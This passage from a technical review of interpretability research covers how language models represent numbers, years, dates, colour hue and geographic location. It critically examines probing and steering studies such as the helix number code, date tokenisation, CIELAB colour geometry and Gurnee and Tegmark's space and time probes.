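To test the helix, they gave GPT-J, an older open model, sums with one number changed, and replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21 logits, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real activation and 6.13 for that activation's first nine principal components. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix's four circles without its line still raised it by 6.83, so addition seems to rely mainly on the repeating part. The fit also held for numbers left out of the fitting, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not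 raise the score in this way.

The helix did worse than the principal components at dividing by five and rounding down (4.55 against 5.24). Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it only to numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J's first principal component has a sharp break at 100, so a single straight line probably doesn't extend from these numbers to the years.

Applying the formula to years is therefore only an illustration, but it shows how the two codes give conflicting distances between years. The table gives the position of three years on each component, with the distances for circles of radius one.

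| Component | 1984 | 1985 | 1994 | Distance, 1984 to 1985 | Distance, 1984 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1984 | 1985 | 1994 | 1 | 10 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° | 2.00 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 288° | 0° | 288° | 1.18 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 144° | 180° | 144° | 0.62 | 0 |
| Period 100 | 302.4° | 306° | 338.4° | 0.06 | 0.62 |

The line and the circle with period 100 place 1984 close to 1985. The circles with the three shorter periods separate these two years but put 1984 and 1994 at the same point. If all four circles have the same radius, their combined distance from 1984 is 2.40 radii for 1985 and only 0.62 for 1994. The line would have to advance by at least 0.23 radii each year to make 1985 the nearer of the two overall. In the fitted helix, circles with longer periods are larger, which makes 1985 relatively closer than it would be with equal circles. 1884 and 1984 coincide on every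 circle, so only the line separates them.

### Do the circles encode digits?

The periods of 2, 5 and 10 suggest decimal digits. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva found more direct evidence in separate circles for each digit. Their probes for these circles work poorly in the first three layers, but in the best layer of Mistral 7B they recovered every number in the validation set. Without retraining, the probes for Llama 3 8B were also 68.6% accurate at layer 14 on numbers written as words, from "zero" to "fifty". The digit code works less reliably for words, but it can't simply be a copy of the tokens, because a word like "twenty-two" contains no digit characters.

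*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found a similar development in Gemma. The model's tokeniser supplies digits one at a time, but clear clusters for the digits, arranged in a circle, emerged only in deeper layers.

A regular pattern in the embeddings is weaker evidence than these probes, because it can result solely from how often each number occurs in text. To look for periods, researchers often take the embeddings of all numbers from 0 to 999 and measure how strongly they vary at each frequency. *Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model, but the same peaks appear in a plain list of each number's count in text. People write round numbers more often, and a pattern that repeats every ten numbers also contains waves with periods of 5 and 2.

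The researchers proved that a peak at period 10 is necessary for a linear probe to recognise final digits, but not sufficient. Their proof uses an embedding with a single coordinate. Write a number as n = 10m + r, where r is its final digit, and set

e(n) = A·r + B·m

The size of the peak depends on A and not on B. If A = 1 and B = 0.001, then 984 has the coordinate 4.098 and 975 has 5.097, so the final digit is easy to read. If B = 1, both numbers have the coordinate 102 and the probe can't distinguish them, although the peak is the same size.

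This also happens in trained networks. The researchers trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a probe for its final digits did no better than chance. The transformer's probe scored 85 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect classification is 100. When the researchers replaced each number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's peaks remained but its probes' scores fell to chance. The digit code therefore depends on the contexts in which numbers appear. In existing transformers with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the probes were nearly perfect for periods of 2, 5 and 10, even when a number was spread over several tokens. Models therefore probably also have a digit code for years, which usually take several tokens.

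### Joining the parts of a date

A full date adds a month and a day, and a tokeniser may put parts of both into one token. If a text gives 27 October 1606 as 10271606, Llama 3's tokeniser splits it into "102", "716" and "06". The first token combines the month with the first digit of the day, and the second combines the day's other digit with the first two digits of the year.

Bhatia and colleagues scored such splits with a fragmentation ratio,

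F = 0.10·s + 0.10·l + 0.05·(N − N₀) + 0.30·θ

where s is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up a day, month or year, l is 1 if it loses a separator, N − N₀ is the number of extra tokens compared with an ideal split, and θ measures how much the tokens differ from the ideal ones. Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy on questions about dated events fell as F rose, with a correlation of −0.61. But dates in the distant past and the future are also rarer in training data, which could lower accuracy regardless of how they are split. The formula is also debatable. It gives Gemma's split of 10271606 into single digits a worse score (0.55) than Llama's (0.40), although none of Gemma's tokens mixes a month with a day.

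The researchers asked Qwen2.5 models whether two differently formatted dates were the same. To find where the models combine the parts of a date, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the correct answer. The table shows the first layer where the probe reached 80% accuracy.

| Model size | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12 | never |
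| 1.5 billion | 15 | 16 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 21 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 17 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models join the pieces of a date at earlier layers. This fits the results for older dates and for dates from 2025 to 2599, which gave the same layers as the older dates, but it doesn't fit the results for recent dates. They suggest that the tokeniser splits the "20" in recent years unevenly, but this is hard to reconcile with a tokeniser that gives every digit its own token.

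The choice of date pairs is another possible explanation. The researchers drew the dates at random, so two different dates between 1600 and 2010 almost never share a year. A probe can succeed by checking only whether the years match, even if the model hasn't combined year, month and day. Recent dates all begin with "20" and share a year more often, so the model has to compare more of the date. The later layers may therefore be the better estimate of when the model has combined the full date.

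Bhatia and colleagues also tried to trace the order in which Llama 3 combines the pieces. For the question of whether 03122025 is a valid date, the highest-scoring path ran through "25", "220" and "031" in layers 26 and 27, and then to the answer "yes". The order varied with the date's format and usually didn't go from year to month to day. These findings are tentative because the path depends on a scoring formula that the researchers acknowledge they haven't evaluated.

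A follow-up with 15,000 questions in five languages suggests that splitting dates matters less when the model has seen plenty of text in the language. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) found in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that accuracy on date arithmetic fell sharply with fragmentation in Hausa (correlation −0.97) but hardly at all in English (−0.17). Gemma's tokeniser also breaks up Hausa month names, turning "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba".

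In English, how well linear probes could read parts of the date from a model's activations was a better predictor of its accuracy (r = 0.77). The year was generally more predictive than the month or day. This is consistent with models using an ordered representation of years for date arithmetic, but models that are better overall could also have both higher accuracy and more readable years. The study didn't intervene on the activations to separate these explanations.

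### Smooth over decades, uneven from year to year

The findings of logarithmic spacing and of digit circles are compatible because the experiments compared values at different scales. Comparisons across a wide range mostly reflect magnitude, while comparisons of consecutive values mostly reflect digits. Two values on a circle can be at most one diameter apart, but the distance along a line keeps growing as the values get further apart. Suppose each circle in the helix example has a radius of 1 and the line advances by 0.1 each year. Between 1984 and 1985, the line contributes a distance of 0.1 and the circles contribute 2.4. Between 1884 and 1984, the line contributes 10 and the circles contribute nothing.

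A year's position in time varies smoothly, probably with more space for recent decades, while its final digit, its place within the century and whether it is odd or even all repeat. Evidence for the smooth part comes from tests on years in several models. Evidence for the repeating part comes mainly from plain numbers, but it is supported by two other findings. Gemma has similar activations for years a century apart, and Li and colleagues could read edit distances from later layers.

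The repeating part makes it harder to tell whether the representation of time is continuous. Moving an activation from 1984 to 1985 along a curve through the averages changes the time slightly and the digits a lot, so an abrupt change in the output could come from the time or the digits. A cleaner test would keep the digits fixed and vary the time, for example by comparing "early 1984" with "late 1984". If the representation of time is continuous, the activation for "late 1984" should be closer to 1985 along the directions that encode time, while the final digit stays at 4.

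## Colour hue and lightness

Most colours have no name, unlike years, which each have their own string of digits. English has only a few common words for the shades between blue and green, such as "turquoise" and "aqua". Unlike weekdays, colour words have other colours between them, which a text can specify exactly with numeric codes. If a language model represents hue continuously, its representations of these codes should fill the gaps between those of the colour words. If it sorts colours into named categories, the representations of the codes should cluster near those of the names.

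Researchers have mostly studied how models arrange the words. There is much less evidence about the colours in between.

### Distances between colours

Perceived colour has three dimensions. Hue runs in a circle, from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Lightness runs from black to white, and saturation from grey to vivid. CIELAB, a standard coordinate system, describes each colour with three numbers: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. Hue is the angle around the L axis, and more saturated colours lie further from that axis. The simplest formula for the distance between two colours is

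ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

Colour pairs that are equally far apart in CIELAB look roughly equally different to people, and the smallest difference people notice under controlled conditions is a distance of about 2.3. At a fixed lightness, a hue circle with a radius of 50 has a circumference of 314, or about 137 just-noticeable steps. English has only a handful of common words for these hues, and "green" covers a much larger share of them than "orange".

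Computers usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), each from 0 to 255. In a hex code, each amount is two base-16 digits, so #FF0000 is pure red. Web pages contain many of these codes, often next to the colour's name.

### Colour words in models that never saw a colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran the first careful test in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*. They used data from 51 English speakers who had named 330 colour samples from the Munsell chart, a standard set covering the range of visible colours. They kept the 18 most common terms, including "red", "green", "peach" and "aqua", and assigned each one the average CIELAB position of the samples given that name. They then put the terms into identical sentences about everyday objects and averaged the activations in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three older text-only models.

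The first test measured whether, among the 153 pairs of colour terms, pairs that look more alike also have more similar activations. It scored the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. The best layer of BERT scored 0.24, which means that the rankings by human vision and by activations put two pairs of colours in the same order about 62% of the time. Shuffling the CIELAB positions removed the agreement. The smallest version of BERT scored 0.08 and larger versions scored higher, which suggests that better models of text learn more about colour.

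However, the advantage over simple word statistics is small. The fastText word embeddings scored 0.23, and counts of words that appear within three words of each other scored 0.17. The three language models averaged only 0.14 to 0.19 across all layers.

A second test fitted a linear map from word vectors to the CIELAB coordinates of all 330 samples. The score was the share of variance the map explained, minus the share it explained after the researchers shuffled the coordinates. It reached 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because each sample's vector was an average of the vectors for the names people gave it, weighted by how many people used each name. If half of them called a sample "green" and half "blue", the averaging placed its vector halfway between the vectors for the two words. Even 18 random vectors would preserve these proportions, and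 a linear map could turn the proportions into approximate coordinates. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't control for this, but replacing the word vectors with random ones would. This may also be why plain word counts scored at least 0.70.

Representations of warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better than those of cool colours such as blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects they talk about are often warm-coloured and the backgrounds cool. In the linear test, the difference may arise simply because "green" and "blue" each cover many samples, and samples with the same names get the same vector however different they look.

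Colour terms also matched perception better if they described many different nouns, and less well if they often occurred in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". We would expect these patterns if the models learn colour from the words that appear around colour terms.

### Matching codes to names

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-2 and GPT-3 examples of RGB codes with their colour names, then asked the models to name other codes. For instance, a prompt might contain the primary and secondary colours and several shades of red, followed by the code for navy blue.

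A model could succeed by reproducing memorised tables of colour codes from the web. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that every name got a new code but kept its relations to the other names. They also tested randomly assigned codes. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, named 23% of the colours correctly with the true codes, 21% with rotated codes and 11% with random ones. The GPT-2 models never scored above 11%. GPT-3 could therefore attach its colour words to unfamiliar coordinates, though not very accurately. The scoring was also generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

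In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of 14 spectral colours, given as hex codes. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, and a map that placed similar colours close together reproduced the colour wheel. GPT-4's training included images, but its lead over the older models was no greater for colour than for pitch or taste. The human ratings came from a classic study, so they may have been in the training data.

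The same researchers turned the 330 Munsell samples into hex codes and asked GPT-4 to choose one of 15 names for each. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, its agreement with English speakers was 0.59, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 between separate groups of people. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its main choice for 46 samples, compared with 15 for people. In Russian, GPT-4 separated light blue (*goluboj*) from darker blue (*sinij*), as Russian speakers do.

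Both studies measured answers rather than activations, so they can't show whether the models represent hue continuously. A model that represented only a colour's category could still get many of the names right. The similarity ratings are harder to produce from categories alone, but a model might compute them from the red, green and blue values.

### Descriptions in current models

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the comparison with CIELAB in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Their main English dataset had 4,677 descriptions that people had written for particular colours, such as "dark green" and "dull teal". They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each description and turned the distances between descriptions into similarities:

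K_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²)

Here d_ij is the distance between descriptions i and j, and σ is the median distance. They built a second similarity table from CIELAB, centred both tables and measured how closely the tables matched. The score is one for identical patterns and close to zero for unrelated ones.

The match was weak, between 0 and 0.2 for most of the data. It peaked in the first seven layers, counting the embeddings as layer 0, and then fell by about 80% towards the output. Loyola and colleagues suggest that later layers encode less perceptual similarity and more of what helps predict the next token.

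Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "red" or "green", matched CIELAB three to four times as well as those without one. The table leaves out the smallest Gemma model, for which the researchers compared only 27 descriptions of each kind.

| Model | Basic term, best layer | No basic term, best layer | Basic term, last layer | No basic term, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
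| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Loyola and colleagues conclude that perceptual structure appears mainly when a description names a standard colour category. Shared words could explain much of this. For descriptions with a basic colour term, the best layer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen was the embedding layer, where the model hasn't yet combined any words. "Dark green" and "light green" are similar there because both contain the vector for "green", and the two colours also tend to look alike. This overlap would produce a match with CIELAB even if the model did not represent green as closer to blue than to red.

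The researchers also trained linear probes to tell warm colours from cool ones. In Mistral, the best probe was 96.7% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. They report that probes work best in layers that match CIELAB closely, with a correlation of 0.70 in one case. But only 12.5% of the 120 correlations were statistically significant, so the link is weak. Colours can also be sorted into warm and cool from their names alone.

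The models' arrangements of colours matched each other across languages more closely than they matched human perception. In Llama, similarities between the same colours in different languages matched at 0.71 in the embeddings and 0.56 in the last layer. The scores for language and perception aren't strictly comparable, because this measure tends to rise when there are fewer items. Still, the results are consistent with the arrangement coming from how people write about colours, which only partly matches how colours look. Modell and colleagues found only weak evidence for a circle of hues among colour names, which also fits this explanation.

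### A bowl of hex codes

The colour structure in Llama-3.1-8B is much clearer when the input is a hex code. Bhalla and colleagues used about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of 32. In a plot of the principal components, the colours lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it. This shape is reasonable because all hues meet at black. However, they also meet at white, so a complete colour space would close at both ends, while a paraboloid closes at only one. Bhalla and colleagues identified the shape from the plot and did not report how well a paraboloid fits.

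Llama has a clear colour surface at layer 19, even though its match with CIELAB fades after the early layers. The difference may come from the studies' methods. Loyola and colleagues compared whole activations, which also include information about wording, while Bhalla and colleagues used prompts that differed only in the colour code, so most of the variation came from the colour. A surface confined to a few directions could have little effect on a comparison of whole vectors.

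Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the surface affects the output by steering activations between the averages for neighbouring ranges of hue, as they had done for temperature. They kept enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance. As the activation moved, the probabilities of "red", "orange", "yellow", "green", "blue", "indigo" and "purple" changed gradually and in order.

This shows that the model uses information in these directions to name colours. The evidence for a continuous hue is weaker, because the prompt ends where the model has to produce the name. By layer 19, the activation may already reflect the probabilities of candidate names, so a position between "blue" and "green" could just mean that both words are likely. Late steering between weekdays has the same problem, although more layers remain in the colour case.

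Bhalla and colleagues don't describe a control intervention, such as moving the activation by the same distance in random directions. They steered only around the hue circle, and no one has shown that moving along the bowl makes the model describe a lighter or darker colour.

### The colours between the names

Averaging the embeddings of the tokens in a compound name such as "blue-green" automatically gives a point somewhere between "blue" and "green". Compound names therefore provide evidence about how a model represents intermediate colours only in a later layer, at a single token that has received information from both words. Loyola and colleagues' comparison doesn't provide this evidence, because it averages over tokens and pools compound names with simpler descriptions.

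Hex codes avoid this problem but bring back the conflict between digits and values that makes years hard to study. The greens #7FFF00 and #80FF00 look identical, yet their first two digits both differ. #FF0000 is bright red and #0F0000 is almost black, although only one digit differs. A smooth arrangement of hex codes would therefore be good evidence that the model had computed the colour, provided the arrangement appeared before the model started selecting a name.

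No published work appears to have tested whether activations for individual hex codes spread evenly between the named colours or cluster around them. The bowl-shaped plot includes many codes but no measure of clustering. Nobody appears to have tried the sensitivity test that Gupta and colleagues used to find seven separate weekday states on colour either. It could compare hues within one category, such as two greens, with hues on either side of a boundary. If the model sorts colours by name, equal steps in CIELAB should change its output little within green and quickly at the boundary with blue.

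The closest evidence comes from experiments with images. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed images of coloured shapes to three models that process both images and text. The shapes came in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel of HSV, a simple rearrangement of RGB. The average activations formed a closed loop, but the greens were bunched together. The researchers interpret the bunching as a sign that language categories have warped the loop.

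The choice of colour wheel could account for at least part of the bunching. Equal steps around the HSV wheel don't look equal, and they look especially small among the greens. A yellowish green at 90° and a bluish green at 150° are about 40 apart in CIELAB, while red at 0° and yellow at 60° are about 114 apart. A model that matched human perception would therefore also bunch the greens. Comparing the loop with CIELAB distances would show whether any extra clustering around the colour names remains.

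The uneven spacing seems to affect the models' answers. When the models had to pick the most similar colour from several squares, the similarity between activations predicted their confidence with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance around the HSV wheel. CIELAB distance would have been a fairer comparison here too. Savietto and colleagues leave open whether the warping comes from language. They measured the activations where the image enters the language model, before any of its layers could group the hues by name.

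## Places on a map and dates of works, recalled from names

A language model can place the Lake of the Ozarks in Missouri only if it learned the location during training and recalls it when it reads the name, since the name contains no coordinates. The model must likewise recall the year in which Queen released "Bohemian Rhapsody". Hex codes, temperatures and written years differ from these names because they include the value in digits.

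Names avoid some of the problems with digits. When the text contains the year, 1984 shares its final digit with 1974 and 1994, but nothing in the title of a song from 1984 links it to songs from those years. Thousands of named places also lie between most capitals, so real inputs could fill the map. With names, however, the model may have learned only part of the answer. If it represents a lake as being in Missouri but not where in Missouri, its representation is closer to a list of regions than a map, and the two can look much the same on a plot.

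### Six lists of names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates, and later studies still use these lists. They ran each name through Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and saved the residual stream at the name's last token in every layer.

The world list contains places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The list of historical figures has up to 350 of the best-known people who died in each decade from 1000 BC to AD 2000. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the New York Times between 2010 and 2020. Because many titles are generic, the researchers added the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". They never put works by the same creator in both the training and the test data.

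For each layer, they fitted a ridge probe, which is a linear probe that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ|w|²

Here xᵢ is the activation for name i, and yᵢ is its latitude, longitude or date. The penalty λ discourages large weights, which matters because the probe has 4,096 to 8,192 weights for each value it predicts. The table shows R² on names outside the training data, using activations from 60% of the way through each model.

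| List | Names | Example | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | Cleopatra | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Stephen King's It | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
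| Headlines | 28,389 | (a full headline) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Larger models scored higher on every list. Pythia, an older family of open models, did clearly worse than Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2.

The scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, as we would expect if the model recalls the fact gradually while processing the name. But part of the answer is available from the start. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and also probed the last token's embedding, before any layer had processed it. This probe scored 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at layer 24. For year of death, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.78. The end of a name often reveals its language,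 which narrows down the region. The improvement in later layers comes from processing the whole name.

The model recalls a place's location from its name without being asked for it. Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name changed the probes' scores little. Ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat. Probes dated headlines better from a full stop added at the end than from the last word, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence at its full stop.

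Gurnee and Tegmark also tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons, which can learn curved relationships. These raised R² by 0.02 at most and often lowered it, which they take as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly. The result shows that a linear probe is enough to read the values, but linear probes can also read values arranged along a curve. Another of their results fits a curved shape rather well. When they gave the probe only the leading principal components, it needed few of them to put places and dates in roughly the right order, but many more to predict the coordinates and years accurately. A curve made of waves would produce this pattern, because the slowest waves supply the order and the faster ones straighten the curve.

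### What a list of regions would score

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main objection to their own map, which is that the model might have a separate direction for each country and no other geographic information. The probe could then give each direction a weight equal to the latitude of that country's centre, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The result would look like a world map, but the probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates in its training data.

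R² hardly penalises this. Take values spread evenly over a range of length L, so that their variance is L²/12, and cut the range into n equal bins. If the probe knows only the bin, its best guess is the midpoint, and the remaining error has the variance of a single bin, (L/n)²/12. Therefore

R² = 1 − [(L/n)²/12] / [L²/12] = 1 − 1/n²

Two bins give 0.75, three give 0.89 and seven give 0.98. Identifying only the decade of each work from 1950 to 2020 would therefore score well above all three Llama models. The 70B model's 0.885 is about the score for placing each work only in the early, middle or late third of the period. On a square map divided into a k × k grid, each coordinate scores 1 − 1/k², so 16 regions would give 0.94, compared with the 70B model's 0.91 for the world.

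Real places and dates are not evenly spread, so Barenholtz calculated the scores for actual groups. Placing every location at its country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Dating every historical figure to the average for their century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. In Llama 2 7B, replacing each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The detail within countries therefore contributes little to the score, though it may still be informative, because averaging also removes many individual errors.

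### Leaving out countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark left one country, state or period at a time out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on it. If countries had unrelated directions, the probe could learn nothing about a country missing from its training data. For each name, they measured the proximity error, the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions score 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B.

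| List | What they left out | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving a century or a decade out of the probe's training data had little effect. Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, but the probe still did much better than chance. It usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. This result rules out the possibility that the model represents places only as a list of unrelated regions. Gurnee and Tegmark regard it as only weak evidence for a map, because the model could have features for larger regions that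 cross borders. A feature for Scandinavia, for example, would let the probe place Norway after training on Sweden and Denmark.

The same directions also seem to work for different kinds of names. Leaving a whole category, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data raised the 70B model's average error for world places only from 0.113 to 0.147. The main exception was the list of works, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The predicted dates were still largely in the right order, so the probe was mostly off by a constant.

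Barenholtz ran a harder test by leaving out a whole continent at a time. The predictions from Llama 2 7B were then worse than always guessing the average, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The median longitude error for places in the Americas was 152°. Barenholtz sees this as a failure to generalise, but it is weaker evidence against a smooth sheet than it seems, because the sheet may be curved. A probe on a curved sheet has to add up several waves to approximate a straight line over the longitudes it was trained on, and the sum need not stay straight beyond them.

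The results for historical figures support this interpretation, because the probe could estimate dates within a gap in its training data but not beyond the data's range. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods and left out one at a time. The median error was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, where the probe had to extrapolate. For deaths between 1600 and 1814, with training data on both sides, it was 97 years, about the same as the 101 years for random splits. Guessing the average year of the remaining figures would have missed by more than two centuries.

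### Order within a country

A map, unlike a list of countries, should also put places in the right order within a country. Barenholtz measured this by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlating the remainders. For Llama 2 7B, the correlation was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For historical figures within a century, it was 0.12.

These low correlations understate how much the activations encode about location within countries. A probe is trained to minimise total error, and nearly all the variation in the coordinates is between countries, so its weights mostly separate countries. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe. It could no longer predict absolute positions (R² of 0.01 or less), but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and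 0.53. A list of countries alone can't explain these correlations, but a list of smaller regions could, especially in large countries such as the United States, which contribute most of the variation that remains after subtracting the country averages.

For the historical figures, the correlation barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.13. With a median error of about 95 years, Llama 2 7B places most of them in roughly the right century but captures very little of their order within it.

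Coordinates can be read from word embeddings, which are built from word statistics alone, so Barenholtz also used such embeddings as a baseline. The strongest version gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. On names with such a vector, it reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama 2 7B. For year of death, the fixed vectors scored 0.80 and Llama 0.82. The difference in precision is again larger than the R² scores suggest, because half of Llama's predictions were within 758 km of the true place, compared with 2,448 km for the fixed vectors. The comparison also favours the fixed vectors, because each is already tied to the correct place, even when several places share a name, while Llama has to infer the place from the name.

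Barenholtz did not analyse the US and New York lists, which give direct evidence about detail within a country. Llama 2 7B's score of 0.80 for US places shows that its representations contain much more than the country, though information about the state alone would be enough for a higher score. Little of the map can be recovered for New York City, where the model would need information about streets and neighbourhoods. The 70B model did better there than the smaller ones, but leaving out a borough brought even its error close to chance.

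### Neurons for places and dates

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that read from or write to a direction similar to the probe's. They found several whose weights alone predict location or date fairly well for every category of name. These neurons track place or time across a wide range of values. They are stronger evidence than a probe because they developed without any training on coordinates or dates.

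The activation of one time neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model prompts of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", where the next token determines the decade. They fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values and tracked the most likely next tokens. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. This is good evidence that the neuron influences dates, but three examples are too few to show how reliably it does so, and the test covers only the decade, not the exact year.

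The researchers also switched off four neurons, one at a time, and listed the ten contexts in which each change worsened the model's predictions most. For one place neuron, these were mainly descriptions of climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For another, the next word was often "Europe". In a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" increased by 1.97, which makes the word about seven times less likely. For a time neuron, most of the contexts concerned songs from the early 1990s. These lists cover only the most affected contexts, but they suggest that the model uses location and date to choose words that suit a region or period, which would not require exact coordinates.

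### Moving a city's representation

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the whole representation of a city instead of on single neurons. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, with 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict coordinates, then used each probe's gradient to change a city's activation h in small steps:

h ← h − ∂ℓ/∂h

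Here ℓ is the error between the probe's prediction and a chosen location. Stepping this way moves the city towards that location on the probe's map, and reversing the sign moves it away.

Some of their probes measured error as distance over the Earth's surface, because ordinary squared error treats 180° east and 180° west as opposite ends of the map although they are the same line. With this measure, the predicted city locations formed more recognisable countries. Probes with hidden layers also clearly outperformed linear ones, unlike in Llama 2. This could be because the smaller models represent fewer of the waves that a linear probe needs, but the two studies also used different prompts and error measures.

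The researchers then trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving the representations of cities at an earlier layer towards their true locations improved the classifier's accuracy, moving them away reduced it, and random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the answer. Scores for neighbouring countries shifted together, which would not be expected if the model represented countries as an unrelated list. However, the classifier was not part of the original model, so this shows only that the change survives to the last layer.

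A test on GPT-Neo's own predictions avoids this problem. The prompt named a city and its district and ended with "is located in the country of". Moving the city's representation at layer 12 towards its true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates helped little because the model was already close to its best performance.

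The large drop may only reflect how far the activation moved. With squared error, steps away from the target keep growing as the error grows, while steps towards it shrink. After 80 steps away, the activation may be so far from anything the model normally produces that most predictions would fail. Chen and colleagues don't describe a control for this test that applies a random change of the same size. The answer in both of their tasks is a country, so neither task can distinguish a detailed map from a set of related regions.

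### Learning which functions the model encodes

A standard probe tests whether the activations contain the year or the latitude. Modell developed the Manifold Probe to find out which functions of the year or location the activations contain. If they contain only the decade, for example, a function that is 1 in the 1970s and 0 otherwise should be easier to predict than one that alternates between odd and even years.

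For each function f, the method searches for the f, the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w|w|² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

where zᵢ is the true year of work i. The first term is the probe's error, and the last penalises functions that bend sharply. Without further conditions, the best choice would be f = 0, which is trivial to predict. The method therefore requires each function to have mean zero and variance one, and to be uncorrelated with those it has already found.

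Modell builds f from many small overlapping pieces, f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + β₂h₂(z) + …, so that finding the function means finding the coefficients β. For fixed penalties, the solution comes from a generalised eigenvalue problem:

Mβ = νΣβ

M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S,  A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ,  Σ = HᵀH/n

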